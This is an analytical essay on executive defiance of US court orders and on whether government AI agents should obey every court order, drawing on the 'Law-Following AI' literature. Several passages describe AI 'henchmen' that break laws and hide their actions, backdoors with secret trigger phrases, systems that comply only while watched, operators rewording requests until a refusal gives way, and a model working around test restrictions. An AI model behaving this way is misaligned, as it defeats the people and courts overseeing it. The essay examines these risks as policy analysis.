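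Several judges distrusted that offer. Michelle Childs suggested that Noem "might be a sacrificial lamb", and Cornelia Pillard worried about a criminal referral for someone "who was kept in the dark" (Lynch, 2026, *Trump sweating as court appears likely to pave the way*). Stopping at Noem is a problem because criminal contempt requires a knowing violation, and a cabinet secretary who acted on her lawyers' reading of an order has a good defense. The lawyers may not be liable either if she made the decision.

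At least two judges also raised an allegation by Erez Reuveni, a lawyer whom the Justice Department later fired. Reuveni says that Emil Bove, then a senior official there, told colleagues before the flights that they might have to respond with an obscenity to a judge who blocked the deportations. Bove, now an appeals judge, denies it. If Reuveni is right, somebody in the department was considering open defiance, although its lawyers later told the court only that they had read the order differently.

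Most of the judges seemed inclined to let Boasberg continue, but the court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026. Litman (2026), in *Crucial Hearing on Team Trump's Contempt for the Rule of Law*, describes the question before it as whether Boasberg may keep asking if the administration knowingly defied him. Litman signed a brief on Boasberg's side, but his description is fair. The courts were still deciding this question eighteen months after the flights.

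### The proposal to suspend habeas corpus

The administration also considered suspending habeas corpus for migrants, which Stephen Miller, the deputy White House chief of staff, wanted to do. Hafetz (2026) explains in *Free Speech, Deportation, and the Suspension of Habeas Corpus* that the purpose was to get around the Supreme Court's rulings on the Alien Enemies Act.

Will Scharf, a conservative lawyer who was then the White House staff secretary, argued against the plan to suspend habeas corpus for undocumented migrants in a secret memorandum to Susie Wiles, the chief of staff. The New York Times published the memorandum, dated 29 April 2025, in June 2026. According to Caro (2026), in *Trump administration proposed suspending habeas corpus for undocumented migrants*, Scharf argued that the Constitution allows suspension only in a rebellion or invasion and that only Congress may order it.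 He also wrote that the writ exists to stop officials from imprisoning or executing people arbitrarily. The Washington Examiner's *White House lawyer raised alarms over Stephen Miller habeas corpus proposal* reports that he warned of a major constitutional battle and advised against following Lincoln's example.

Scharf went too far when he wrote that the Supreme Court requires some alternative process even where Congress has explicitly suspended habeas corpus. In *Boumediene* the Court required a substitute for the Guantánamo prisoners because nobody claimed that Congress had suspended the privilege. Scharf's main point, that the president cannot suspend habeas corpus alone, is the same one Taney made in *Merryman*.

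Reason's account credits the advice of Scharf, a White House lawyer, with ending the debate. This is plausible, but the advice did not settle the matter at once, because Miller was still talking publicly about suspension on 9 May, ten days after the memorandum was dated. A week later the Supreme Court again blocked deportations under the Alien Enemies Act, and the claim of an invasion by a gang was doing badly in the lower courts. Any of this may have helped dissuade the president. Hafetz noted in September 2026 that Trump had still not suspended habeas corpus.

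The episode is the reverse of what happened in July 1861, when Lincoln's attorney general wrote the opinion the president needed. It is mildly encouraging that a loyal lawyer could talk a White House out of openly claiming emergency power. But this check works only if someone present is willing to object and the president is willing to listen, and the public learned of the episode more than a year later.

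### How often judges have found violations

The best attempt to count how often the Trump administration has resisted courts is an Associated Press review of hundreds of pages of court records, which Thanawala (2026) reported in May in *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*. In the administration's first 15 months, district judges found that it had violated an order in at least 31 lawsuits about policies such as mass layoffs, spending cuts and deportations. That was about one in eight of the lawsuits in which courts had at least temporarily blocked an administration action. Judges also found more than 250 instances of noncompliance in individual immigration cases, such as failing to return property or keeping prisoners past their release date.

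Legal scholars and former judges told the AP that they could recall at most a few such violations in any other recent full presidential term, including Trump's first. That comparison relies on memory, and the second Trump administration had faced unusually many lawsuits, more than 700 by then. Still, the gap is too large to be mostly the result of faulty memory.

After the government sent thousands of immigration agents to Minnesota, the federal court there made its own count of violated orders. In January 2026 its chief judge, Patrick Schiltz, listed 97 orders in 66 cases that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had violated. The US attorney replied that his office had redoubled its efforts and that things had improved considerably. Schiltz then published a second list, in the *Tobay Robles v. Noem Supplemental Order* (2026), which adds 113 orders in 77 cases. Most of the new violations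 came after the first list appeared.

Some of these violations look more like indifference than resistance. In one Minnesota case, a judge ordered ICE to release a man named Rigoberto S. J., and ICE released him in a state he did not know, without his identity papers. According to Judge Provinzino's order (2026), he spent the night in a shelter, and his lawyer got him home with donated flight miles. It is hard to see how any emergency could have required officers to keep his papers.

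### The administration's answer

The White House told the AP that higher courts had overturned "unlawful district court rulings" and that it would "continue to comply with lawful court rulings". Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, said officials were "generally complying, appealing and winning". He argued that they would be losing if they were routinely defying orders.

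Some evidence supports this. The AP found that in 15 of the 31 lawsuits a higher court had allowed the underlying policy, limited what the district judge could do about the violation, or both. On 29 September 2026, the day the D.C. Circuit heard J.G.G., the Supreme Court let the administration continue deporting people to countries other than their own (News From The States' *US Supreme Court allows Trump to resume deportations outside immigrants' home countries*, 2026). Of the judges who found violations, 22 were Democratic appointees and 7 were Republican appointees, which may partly reflect where opponents chose to sue. In about seven of every eight lawsuits where a court blocked a policy, no judge found a violation.

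Under the collateral bar rule, winning on appeal does not excuse breaking an order before the appeal. Justice Sonia Sotomayor complained in a June 2025 dissent that her colleagues were rewarding noncompliance by granting the government relief. If she is right, the government's success in the Supreme Court partly causes the violations, because an official who expects to win on appeal loses little by ignoring a district judge for a few weeks.

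The White House statement promised to comply with "lawful" rulings. Taken literally, that leaves the administration to decide which rulings are lawful, which is Paulsen's position. The press office may not have intended that meaning, and the Solicitor General's promise to the Supreme Court in 2025 was much firmer.

### The Colorado contempt finding

In November 2026 Charlotte Sweeney, a federal judge in Colorado, held the government in contempt because officers had released Ramon Quintero Alvarez on her order and immediately rearrested him. Quintero Alvarez, a Mexican-born father of two who had lived in the United States since the early 1990s, had been in immigration detention since February and had petitioned for habeas corpus without a lawyer. On 20 October Sweeney gave the government a week to justify holding him, and ordered his release within 24 hours if it filed nothing. The government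 did not respond.

On 27 October officers walked him out of the detention center in Aurora and arrested him again outside. The government told Sweeney in its next report that ICE had released him, had immediately detained him again, and would not argue that the new detention was lawful, yet it kept him locked up. WorkersRights.News' *ICE's Denver chief admits ordering re-arrests of court-freed immigrants* (2026) quotes the report.

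ICE re-arrested at least 18 people in Colorado between 27 October and 4 November. Nathan Rasper, the acting head of its Denver office, testified that he had ordered the re-arrests orally after hearing that colleagues in Minnesota were doing the same. He thought they were lawful once officers had fixed "paperwork errors" in the original arrests. His deputy, Nichole Black, said the order applied to people with some kind of criminality. Rahman (2026) notes in *Judge blasts ICE over "ridiculous" justification for migrant arrest* that prosecutors had dropped Quintero Alvarez's most recent charges in April.

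Sweeney ruled on 18 November. *YES!! Court Charges ICE, Blanche with Contempt* (Mitchell, 2026) is a gleeful commentary, but it quotes the ruling at length. Sweeney found clear and convincing evidence that officials knew of a valid order and violated it. Black had read the order but believed that she could still re-detain the man, partly because she had wrong information about his charges. Sweeney wrote that nothing in the Constitution could support a belief that agents may "re-shackle a habeas petitioner within a minute" of his release.

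She held Black and the government in contempt but imposed no penalty. Rasper had sworn that the practice was over, and Sweeney accepted that this "cured" the contempt but warned that she regarded his promise as binding (MPR News' *Colorado judge finds ICE in contempt for instant re-arrests*, 2026). The hearings seem to have been enough to stop the re-arrests. The ACLU of Colorado, which argued against ICE in the case, says that the government's lawyers also told the court on 9 November that the practice had ended (*Quintero Alvarez v. Baltazar, et al. (Amicus)*, 2026).

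Something similar happened in Minnesota in January, when Schiltz ordered the acting director of ICE to appear in person and explain why a prisoner was still in custody. The government released the prisoner within hours, according to Balls & Strikes' *The Trump Justice Department Is Way Too Comfortable Violating Court Orders* (2026). Officials still seem to dislike explaining themselves under oath, which fits Parrillo's older finding that contempt works mainly through shame. But this pressure worked one case at a time, and it did not stop Colorado officials from copying a practice already before judges in Minnesota.

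### What officials say in court

Outside court, officials have used the language of emergency freely. The proclamation of March 2025 described an invasion, and a Homeland Security spokesperson called the limits on re-arrests "nothing short of sabotage". After Schiltz published his first list, another spokesperson said the department would not be deterred by activists "either in the streets or on the bench" (Bloomberg Government's *ICE Blasted by Minneapolis Judge for Violating 96 Orders*). Vice President JD Vance has suggested that a president could ignore court orders.

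In court, however, the AP found that Justice Department lawyers generally deny any violation and argue about what words mean, what an order covers, or whether a later appeal ruling has changed it. They have argued over the word "removing", for example, and over "facilitate" in the case of Kilmar Abrego Garcia. The administration deported him to El Salvador in March 2025 despite an immigration judge's order, and later admitted the error. When the Supreme Court upheld an order to "facilitate" his release, the government argued that this meant only clearing away obstacles inside the United States. It brought him back in June, nearly two months after the Court's ruling.

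Arguments about the scope of court orders are just as common. A judge told Homeland Security to stop making disaster grants depend on states' help with immigration enforcement. The department kept the condition in some grants but said it would apply only if a higher court overturned the injunction. The judge called this "ham-handed". Another judge permanently barred the Education Department from ending certain grants for school psychologists and social workers. The department then offered the money for only six months at first and pointed out that the injunction did not forbid this.

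Officials have also denied that a court order applies to them. When Judge Sunshine Sykes in California rejected the policy of holding immigrants without bond, a senior Justice Department official said that her ruling was not binding, and detention without bond continued across the country. The administration's position had merit in this case, because in March 2026 an appeals court held that she had probably exceeded her authority by requiring bond hearings nationwide.

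The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, but none of the officials quoted in the 2026 cases above relied on the older argument. This is fairly weak evidence of restraint, since those cases concern migrants and grants and have little to do with the war.

Defendants in contempt cases prefer to argue about an order's wording because they gain little by pleading that the order was wrong or that there was an emergency. They can plead that the order was unclear or did not cover what they did, and a competent lawyer will choose that defense whatever the client's motive was. The court record is therefore good evidence of what officials are willing to argue, but poor evidence of why they acted. Some of those who kept the planes flying may well have believed they were protecting the country from an invasion.

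### Why a rule against open defiance misses most of this

Few of the officials in these cases would have thought that a rule forbidding only knowing defiance applied to them. Black said that she thought re-arrest was allowed. According to the government, Noem acted on a permissible reading of the order. The officers who sent a man home without his papers may not have thought about the order at all. Even when a judge suspects that an official's reading was a pretext, proving it can take years, as in J.G.G., while the harm happens on the first night.

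An emergency exception would have made little difference to these arguments. An official who can decide for herself that "removing" does not include handing a prisoner to a foreign jailer already has most of the freedom that a necessity exception would give her, without having to show that there is an emergency. This weakens the case for the exception a little, because officials who want to avoid an order have easier ways to do so. It is also a problem for people who think an exceptionless duty to obey would be enough, because the duty covers only what the order requires, and a great deal depends on who interprets the order.

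One remedy is to write tighter orders. After the re-arrests, two other Colorado judges rewrote their release orders to forbid quick re-detention. This prevents one way of evading an order, but a judge cannot anticipate every other way, and a longer order gives someone reading it in bad faith more wording to exploit.

Officials who misread a court order are not always acting in bad faith, since sensible judges can disagree about what an order requires. Four Minnesota judges have considered whether an immediate re-arrest violates a release order. Judge John Tunheim wrote that letting a man "step one foot outside a cell" is not release in any sense, and one colleague agreed. The other two declined to order the men's release again. The government's lawyer told Tunheim that he preferred to think of the re-arrest "as a new arrest". No appeals court had decided the question by mid-November.

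A better test is whether an official who knows that the judge may read the order differently asks him, and keeps things as they are until he answers. In J.G.G. that would have meant leaving the men on the planes, or at an American base, for another few hours. In Colorado it would have meant using the week the government had before 27 October to file a one-page motion asking whether ICE could release Quintero Alvarez and arrest him again on the same day.

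## The argument for government AI that obeys every court order

The judges in Colorado and Minnesota could at least question the people who had broken their orders. If an agency gives the same work to AI agents, AI systems that carry out whole tasks on a computer, a judge may find that no person ever read the order. Someone therefore has to decide in advance what the agents will do when a court order conflicts with an agency head's instructions.

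The fullest proposal is *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues. They argue that the law should put duties directly on AI agents. In high-stakes work, above all in government, they want developers to design agents that refuse to break the law even when the people the agents work for tell them to.

### Law-following AI and AI henchmen

A loyal AI agent follows the instructions of its principal, meaning whoever it works for, and does so for the principal's benefit. Its developer still has to decide what it will do when breaking the law would help the principal. The developer could build what the four authors call an AI henchman, which breaks the law whenever the benefit to the principal outweighs the risk. A henchman would still obey many laws, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop would be far worse for him than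 a slow journey. A law-following AI would refuse to break the law even if it were certain that nobody would find out.

At present the law puts duties on people and organizations, so strictly speaking an AI agent cannot break it. "Law-Following AI" proposes making agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have any rights, because an agent can read a law, work out whether an act would violate it, and behave accordingly. Today's models can read an injunction directly, whereas legal scholars used to assume that a programmer would have to translate it into code first.

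More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. Some feared that putting duties on AI agents would draw attention away from the companies that build them, and others thought that an agent accused of breaking the law would need some rights, such as a right to counsel (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). Neither objection matters much for court orders, because an injunction already binds the government agency, and what the agency does through its software is the agency's own act.

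*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before a government agency deploys an AI agent, it should have to test the agent and show that it reaches a minimum score for following the law. Immunity rules protect the state and its officials from many lawsuits, so the threat of paying damages afterwards is weak. The paper suggests that Congress make this testing a condition of agencies' AI funding. The requirement would apply to surveillance, investigation, prosecution, policing and prisons, but probably not to an agent that designs leaflets for national parks.

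The tests would be hard to write because, as O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan point out, an agent may behave well only while someone is watching, or may contain a backdoor that lets a user switch off its constraints with a secret phrase. Testing could also delay useful systems, which the four authors treat as perhaps the most serious objection, citing *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) from the research organization Forethought. They also consider keeping AI agents out of government altogether, but are skeptical because agents could improve public services and the government may need trusted AI to check untrusted AI.

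### Laws and court orders

O'Keefe and colleagues care more that AI agents obey the Constitution and laws against murder than laws against jaywalking, and they accept that an agent might sometimes take an action it judges may be illegal. It can be hard to predict how a law applies to new facts, and some disobedience probably helps legal systems develop. The workshop's participants also noted that people dislike perfect enforcement, even of traffic laws they approve of.

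These reasons support leniency about laws, but they are poor grounds for leniency about court orders, because a judge who issues an order has already applied the law to the facts. American courts also treat violations of orders more strictly than violations of laws, as the Birmingham marchers found in 1963. That rule was hard on ministers protesting against their own government, but it is much easier to defend when the injunction binds the government and a piece of software has to obey it.

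There is a case for a stricter rule than the four authors propose. Under it, a government AI would obey every court order that binds its agency until a court changed or stayed the order, whatever its operators told it about an emergency. Some arguments for this rule are stronger than others.

### An order is easier to follow than the law

An agent that follows the law in general has to work out what the law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent relying on its own legal judgment might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide. This method fails for the many rules that bind the executive but never reach a court. Designers would also have to stop the agent from counting on a bribed judge or a pardon.

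Once a court has issued an order, an AI system does not need to predict how the court will rule. The order specifies who must do what, often by a certain time, and the system can check the court's docket to see whether the order is genuine and still in force. In the foreign-aid case of February 2025, a payment system could have determined without any legal theory whether it had paid by the deadline.

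Not all orders are that clear. Government lawyers have recently disputed the meaning of "removing" and "facilitate" in court orders, and an agent that accepted its agency's reading of such words would not have complied. The best response to an unclear order is to keep things as they are while the agency's lawyers ask the judge what it means, which would have worked for the officials in J.G.G. This should be easier for software than for people, because software feels no pressure to keep a schedule or please a superior unless someone designs it that way. But waiting can violate an order that sets a deadline.

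### People who refuse, and people who talk

The four authors argue that a would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse to help. In one of their hypotheticals, a president orders a team of military AI agents to kill a rival candidate, and the agents hack the candidate's campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human soldiers would have had a legal duty to refuse. In its 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Forethought also studied how a small group could use AI to seize power.

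Officials have a weaker record of upholding ordinary court orders. Will Scharf's memorandum against suspending habeas corpus is a good example of a human check, but the deputy marshal in Murphy v. Porter did what Lincoln told him, and the officers who re-arrested prisoners in Colorado also followed orders. Replacing people who seldom refuse with AI normally loses less than the paper suggests, though it may lose a great deal in the rare case where a refusal would have mattered.

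Human officials also reveal what happens inside the government. The deputy in Murphy told the court what Lincoln had ordered, and a fired Justice Department lawyer, Erez Reuveni, made the allegation about Emil Bove. An AI henchman would not volunteer such information, and its operators could erase its memory. Full logs would be better evidence than either man's recollection, but only if the agency had to keep them and a judge could read them.

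### Nobody to fine or jail

A judge cannot jail an AI agent, and fining one would be pointless. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prisoner who will go blind without daily medicine. A warden who wants to punish him forges a doctor's note to stop the doses, and the prisoner's lawyer cannot seek a court order until the next day, when it is too late. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue, and the state will usually pay the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, the civil rights statute does not apply because the agent is not a "person", and the staff are not liable because the forged note deceived them. The state may also be immune, which would leave the prisoner with no compensation.

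A court could order the agency's head to keep its agents within the law, but an agent acting as her henchman would then look for ways to serve her without exposing her to contempt of court. It might hide what it had done even from her.

An official would still feel the shame Parrillo describes if a judge could show that she was responsible. The J.G.G. inquiry shows how hard that can be even when everyone involved is human. If an AI system had read the order and carried on, perhaps nobody would have known. Few scholars at the Cambridge workshop disputed that liability will deter government AI less than it deters officials. This difference may be the strongest argument for requiring government AI to obey every court order, although the problem of false emergencies bears more directly on whether that rule should have exceptions.

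### One reading, applied everywhere

Many of ICE's violations in Minnesota were apparently separate acts of carelessness, and in Colorado any of the officers told to re-arrest prisoners could have refused. If one model handled every release, one misreading of a court order would affect every prisoner on the same day. One correction would also reach them all, which is an advantage of automation.

The same uniformity could give one judge too much power. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge might change how every law-following agent in the country interprets the law, and they suggest sending such disputes to a panel of three randomly chosen judges. A rule that covers only court orders avoids most of this problem, because an agent would carry out the order for the parties without adopting the judge's reasoning in other cases, much as Lincoln thought a president should.

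### Claims of emergency

An operator can claim an emergency by typing one sentence, and an AI agent usually has little to check the claim against except what the same operator supplies. Officials have been wrong about such claims even under oath, and the commanders in Hawaii admitted their error in 1944 only when questioned at a hearing.

An agent that set aside court orders whenever its operators reported a grave enough emergency would have something like the backdoor that O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan fear, except that the trigger phrase would be public knowledge. Officials would learn which descriptions made the agent disregard a court order and would use them, much as Governor Sterling called low oil prices an insurrection to justify martial law.

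Such an agent would refuse to defy a court order even in a real emergency. The workshop's participants raised a similar concern about autonomous weapons, since one that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target can endanger the soldiers relying on it. But courts seldom issue orders in the middle of a battle, and an official who is sure of the danger can still act herself, as Jefferson's officer did, and answer for it.

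### Three duties

"Obeying a court order" covers three duties that a designer has to distinguish. A system can do what the judge required, refuse to help anyone violate the order, or enforce the order against its own agency, for example by unlocking a cell after its operators have told it not to.

The arguments most clearly support a duty to refuse, which is also the core of the proposal for law-following AI. A system needs no special powers to decline a task. If it has misread the court order, a person can still do the work, and the agency's lawyers can go to the judge. The system must also refuse to lie to a court or falsify a log, since either would help the agency get away with a violation.

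Refusing to help defy a court is not enough when the court's order requires action. A payment system that stopped working in February 2025 would have put the agency in breach by midnight. If the task is already its job, the system should carry out the order even if told to hold the money. If its operators then take the task away or switch it off, it should let them. The agency may then be defying the court, but a judge can identify and question the person responsible.

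The arguments for obeying court orders mostly count against giving an AI a duty to enforce them. A system that cannot verify an emergency also cannot easily verify that its operators are acting in bad faith, or that a higher court has not just stayed the order. Its mistakes would also spread across the agency, for example by wrongly releasing prisoners. Courts can already enforce their orders through contempt powers and marshals. Those tools are weak, but judges and marshals are accountable for how they use them.

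Congress could still require an agency's systems to report to courts. A system could, for example, automatically send judges the kind of prisoner lists that Lincoln's secretaries withheld. It would not be acting against its operators, because Congress would have assigned the task and the agency would know about it.

### What developers' rules say

Whether government AI obeys court orders depends largely on the companies that train the models. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the two leading sets of company rules for models as they stood in early 2025. In the constitution it published for Claude in 2023, Anthropic favored responses "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to "comply with applicable laws". Neither passage mentions courts. Both probably cover injunctions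 by implication, but neither settles what a model should do when a government lawyer says an injunction does not apply.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a constitution that mainly explains why Claude should act in certain ways but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When Claude's aims conflict, the constitution generally gives priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This reasoning is compatible with a system that refuses to violate a court order but lets its operators switch it off, and it weighs strongly against one that enforces such orders against them. It is less clear whether an agency head who tells Claude to ignore a judge is exercising appropriate oversight, and a rule that named court orders would remove that doubt.

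### Anthropic, the Pentagon and "any lawful use"

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, fought over who decides what an AI model may lawfully do. Anthropic's terms for national security customers banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the court's opinion, he gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and the company refused the day before.

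President Trump and Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August a judge in San Francisco ruled against one of the designations. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the record behind the government's actions "slim".

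The government did better in the other case. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second designation because it was reluctant to manage the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September a panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

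The phrase "any lawful use" falls short of law-following AI because the government's own lawyers decide what is lawful until a court rules, and courts never rule on many of the rules that bind the executive. Anthropic's terms had the opposite weakness, since they let a private company forbid uses that might be legal. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that national security cannot end judicial review but objects to a supplier reserving control over lawful military uses.

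A rule about court orders would not have settled this dispute, because no court had forbidden the uses that Anthropic refused. But both sides could probably have accepted such a rule. It would not make the military rely on a company's judgment, and the department could hardly call a use lawful after a judge had prohibited it, unless it claimed the order was void.

The dispute also shows why developers' own rules are a weak way to ensure that government AI obeys court orders. The San Francisco judge had found that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" Claude once it was running inside the government's secure systems, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The developer therefore has to settle how Claude will respond to an injunction before delivering it. A department that dislikes the result can buy from someone else, as this one set out to do, but a condition that Congress attached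 to the funding would bind every supplier.

### The president's power to interpret the law

The president, usually through the Justice Department, can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress may require AI agents that would sometimes refuse to follow such an interpretation. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that Congress may, but they want the case to be airtight because the current Supreme Court is sympathetic to broad claims of executive power.

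The objection has some force against an AI agent that acts on its own reading of surveillance law instead of the president's, but it is much weaker against a rule that only requires AI to obey court orders. The dominant version of departmentalism already requires presidents to carry out judgments, so the rule takes away nothing they were entitled to. Someone who agrees with Paulsen that presidents may refuse to carry out mistaken judgments will disagree, and will add that Congress cannot use its control of spending to remove a constitutional power.

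Baude's exception for judgments given without jurisdiction is harder to answer, because a president could not use an agent that obeyed every court order to disregard such a judgment. But he could still have a person do it, and that person would run the same risk as Wilson's sheriff.

This reply holds only while agencies employ people who can do the work without the system. Otherwise, denying the president the use of the system could in practice deny him the power, and his lawyers would have a much better argument. Agencies would therefore need to keep enough trained staff to run detention, payments and policing by hand, which is the kind of large expense that automation is supposed to remove.

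## The argument for an emergency exception in government AI, and whether it can be kept narrow

The rule that government AI should obey every court order is fairly easy to accept as long as an official who is sure of a danger can still do the work by hand. The case for an emergency exception starts from situations where she cannot, because there is no time or because nobody is left who knows how.

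### An order that would drown a town

There is no clear historical example of a court order that would have caused mass death, so this one is invented. Suppose a state agency uses an AI system to run the gates of a dam. Farmers have sued over their share of the water, and a judge has ordered the agency to release none before Monday. On Saturday night a storm fills the reservoir much faster than anyone forecast. Unless the gates open within forty minutes, the dam will fail above a town of 20,000 people, and the judge is not answering her phone. A human gatekeeper would open the gates and explain herself on Monday, and it is hard to imagine any judge fining her, but an AI system that obeyed every order to the letter would keep the gates shut.

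People who want an exception think it perverse to build a machine that does worse here than an ordinary employee. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) make a more general version of the point in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of research on AI systems that follow the law. They accept that strict compliance can be unjust or harmful. The law itself excuses some violations through the defense of necessity, and some lawbreaking, such as civil disobedience, can be morally desirable. Most laws also assume that the authorities will enforce them only some of the time. The survey describes the "resistibility" of law as "a feature, not a bug". It gives the example of a self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit during a medical emergency, when the public and lawmakers quietly accept that a human driver would not.

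Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author of "Law-Following AI", is also an author of this survey, so the concession comes partly from a supporter of the idea. But the survey also warns that systems which choose the laws they follow could make the law more ambiguous, undermine its equal application and eventually erode the rule of law. It does not settle how to weigh that danger against that of rigid obedience.

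The speeding example gives little support for an exception to court orders. A speed limit applies to everyone, and a driver has nobody to ask for permission to exceed it, but an injunction binds a few parties who can ask the judge to change it. The dam example is stronger because nobody could reach the judge in time.

### When nobody is left to act

In 1861 General Cadwalader had a fort full of soldiers who could guard a prisoner even if a clerk objected. An agency that has automated its work for ten years may have nobody who can run a jail or a payment system by hand. If its AI then refuses a task, the agency cannot do it, so the refusal has far more effect than one employee's would.

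Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought and a co-author of its report on AI-enabled coups, wants government AI to follow the law instead of a leader. In episode 46 of the AXRP podcast, the host, Daniel Filan, argued that a country can be too stable, noting that the United States exists because part of another state broke away illegally. Davidson largely agreed. He had thought that a sensible version of today's law would leave enough room for change, but he now accepted that it might lock in too much. Once a government has automated its offices and army, he said, it will have "implicitly baked in" what they do in a constitutional crisis. He saw no neutral way to set this, because today the outcome depends on a power struggle and a good deal of chance.

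Davidson is right that a rule of obeying every court order is not neutral, because it decides a crisis in advance in favor of the courts, including bad ones. In Pakistan in 2007, a system that obeyed whichever court was sitting would have changed sides as soon as the army replaced the judges. Davidson similarly worried that American justices might join a coup, and he suggested that an AI might follow its prediction of how they would rule if they were acting in good faith.

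However, an emergency exception also settles the outcome of a crisis in advance, in favor of whoever can persuade the AI system that there is an emergency. That will usually be the executive, which already commands the army.

### Kirby and the burning prison

The best legal argument for an exception is that lawyers have long read unstated exceptions into rules. In February 1867 a Kentucky sheriff named Kirby boarded a steamboat bound for Cincinnati and arrested Farris, who was carrying the mail and had been indicted for murder. Federal prosecutors charged Kirby and his helpers under an 1825 law that punished anyone who "knowingly and wilfully" obstructed the mail or its carrier. The law had no exception for sheriffs, and the government's lawyer could cite a ruling by Taney that an officer who detained a mail carrier while serving a warrant was liable.

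In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Kirby* (1868), Justice Stephen Field ruled for the sheriff. He wrote that judges should presume that a legislature intended exceptions wherever its general words would otherwise lead to "injustice, oppression, or an absurd consequence". He cited an old law of Bologna that severely punished anyone who drew blood in the streets, but did not apply to a surgeon who opened the vein of a man who had collapsed in a fit. He also cited an old English statute that made it a felony to break out of prison, but exempted a prisoner escaping a fire, since "he is not to be hanged because he would not stay to be burnt".

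Kolt and colleagues list this rule against absurd readings among those that designers might adapt to keep AI systems faithful to the spirit of the law. It fits government AI rather well. Suppose an AI system runs a jail, and a court has ordered it to keep a prisoner locked up. If the jail caught fire, nobody would think the order required the prisoner's cell door to stay shut.

The Kirby case is weaker support for disobeying a judge than it looks. Kirby was carrying out a court's warrants, so the exception kept a law about the mail from interfering with a court. Statutes also need such exceptions more than court orders do, because legislators cannot foresee every case, while a judge writes for one dispute and the parties can tell her what she has overlooked. Kirby also did not have the final say on his exception, since he was federally indicted for the arrest and had to wait for a court to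 decide that he had been right.

The argument for an exception holds up only where the judge did not consider the emergency. If the judge in the water case never thought about floods, opening the gates fills a gap in her order, and she would almost certainly approve. But if she heard evidence about the flood and ordered the gates shut anyway, opening them would override her decision. Taney had Cadwalader's letter about the danger when he refused to postpone Merryman's case, so *Kirby* does not help the general. An agency could exploit even this limited exception by keeping quiet about a danger in court and then claiming that the judge had not considered it, so the exception would have to be limited to dangers the agency could not have raised earlier.

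Hernandez Delgado (2025) raises a more basic objection in *The Law-Following AI Framework*. She argues that a system that can tell the letter of a law from its spirit must already be capable of moral and social reasoning, which brings back the disputes about values that law-following AI was meant to avoid. This is a serious problem for vague statutes and a small one for the dam, where reasonable people agree on the answer. But officials who want to disobey a judge usually think their case is easy too, so it matters a great deal who applies the exception. Five designs seem worth testing.

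### Letting the AI judge the emergency

A system that judged necessity for itself would be the fastest, and it is the only design that would save the town if no one is awake. Although the model would formally decide, in practice the decision would be split between the developer, who sets how much danger justifies an exception, and the operators, who supply most of the facts.

An adapted version of Davidson's suggestion would have the system predict whether a higher court acting in good faith would put the order on hold. This works well for the dam but badly for the kind of order that presidents actually resist, because lawyers still disagree about what an impartial court would have said in 1861.

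Operators could cheat by feeding the system false reports, but simply repeating a request may be enough. Kolt and colleagues point out that language models do not always give the same output for the same input, which could make high-stakes decisions more arbitrary. An operator who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again until one attempt succeeds. Logs would show the attempts, but someone would have to read them in time to intervene.

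The design also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. If the system disobeys on its own judgment, the head of the agency can truthfully testify that she told it to obey. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Bryan* (1950) that proving inability to comply is ordinarily a complete defense to contempt, so a judge could have nobody to punish for the violation.

It also assumes that models stay within the limits they are given. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes models exploiting gaps in its test restrictions, and the company reported in October 2026 that when Claude took unintended actions on real websites, it had mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", where a system obeys the law during evaluation but behaves differently once oversight weakens. Permission to disobey courts in emergencies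 would make this harder to detect, since a system that had gone wrong could look much the same from outside as one correctly applying its exception.

### A certificate from the executive

Under another design, the AI obeys every court order unless a named official certifies an emergency. This puts Bates's 1861 rule into software. The system can verify the signature but not the emergency, so a president who wants to ignore a judge only has to sign a certification.

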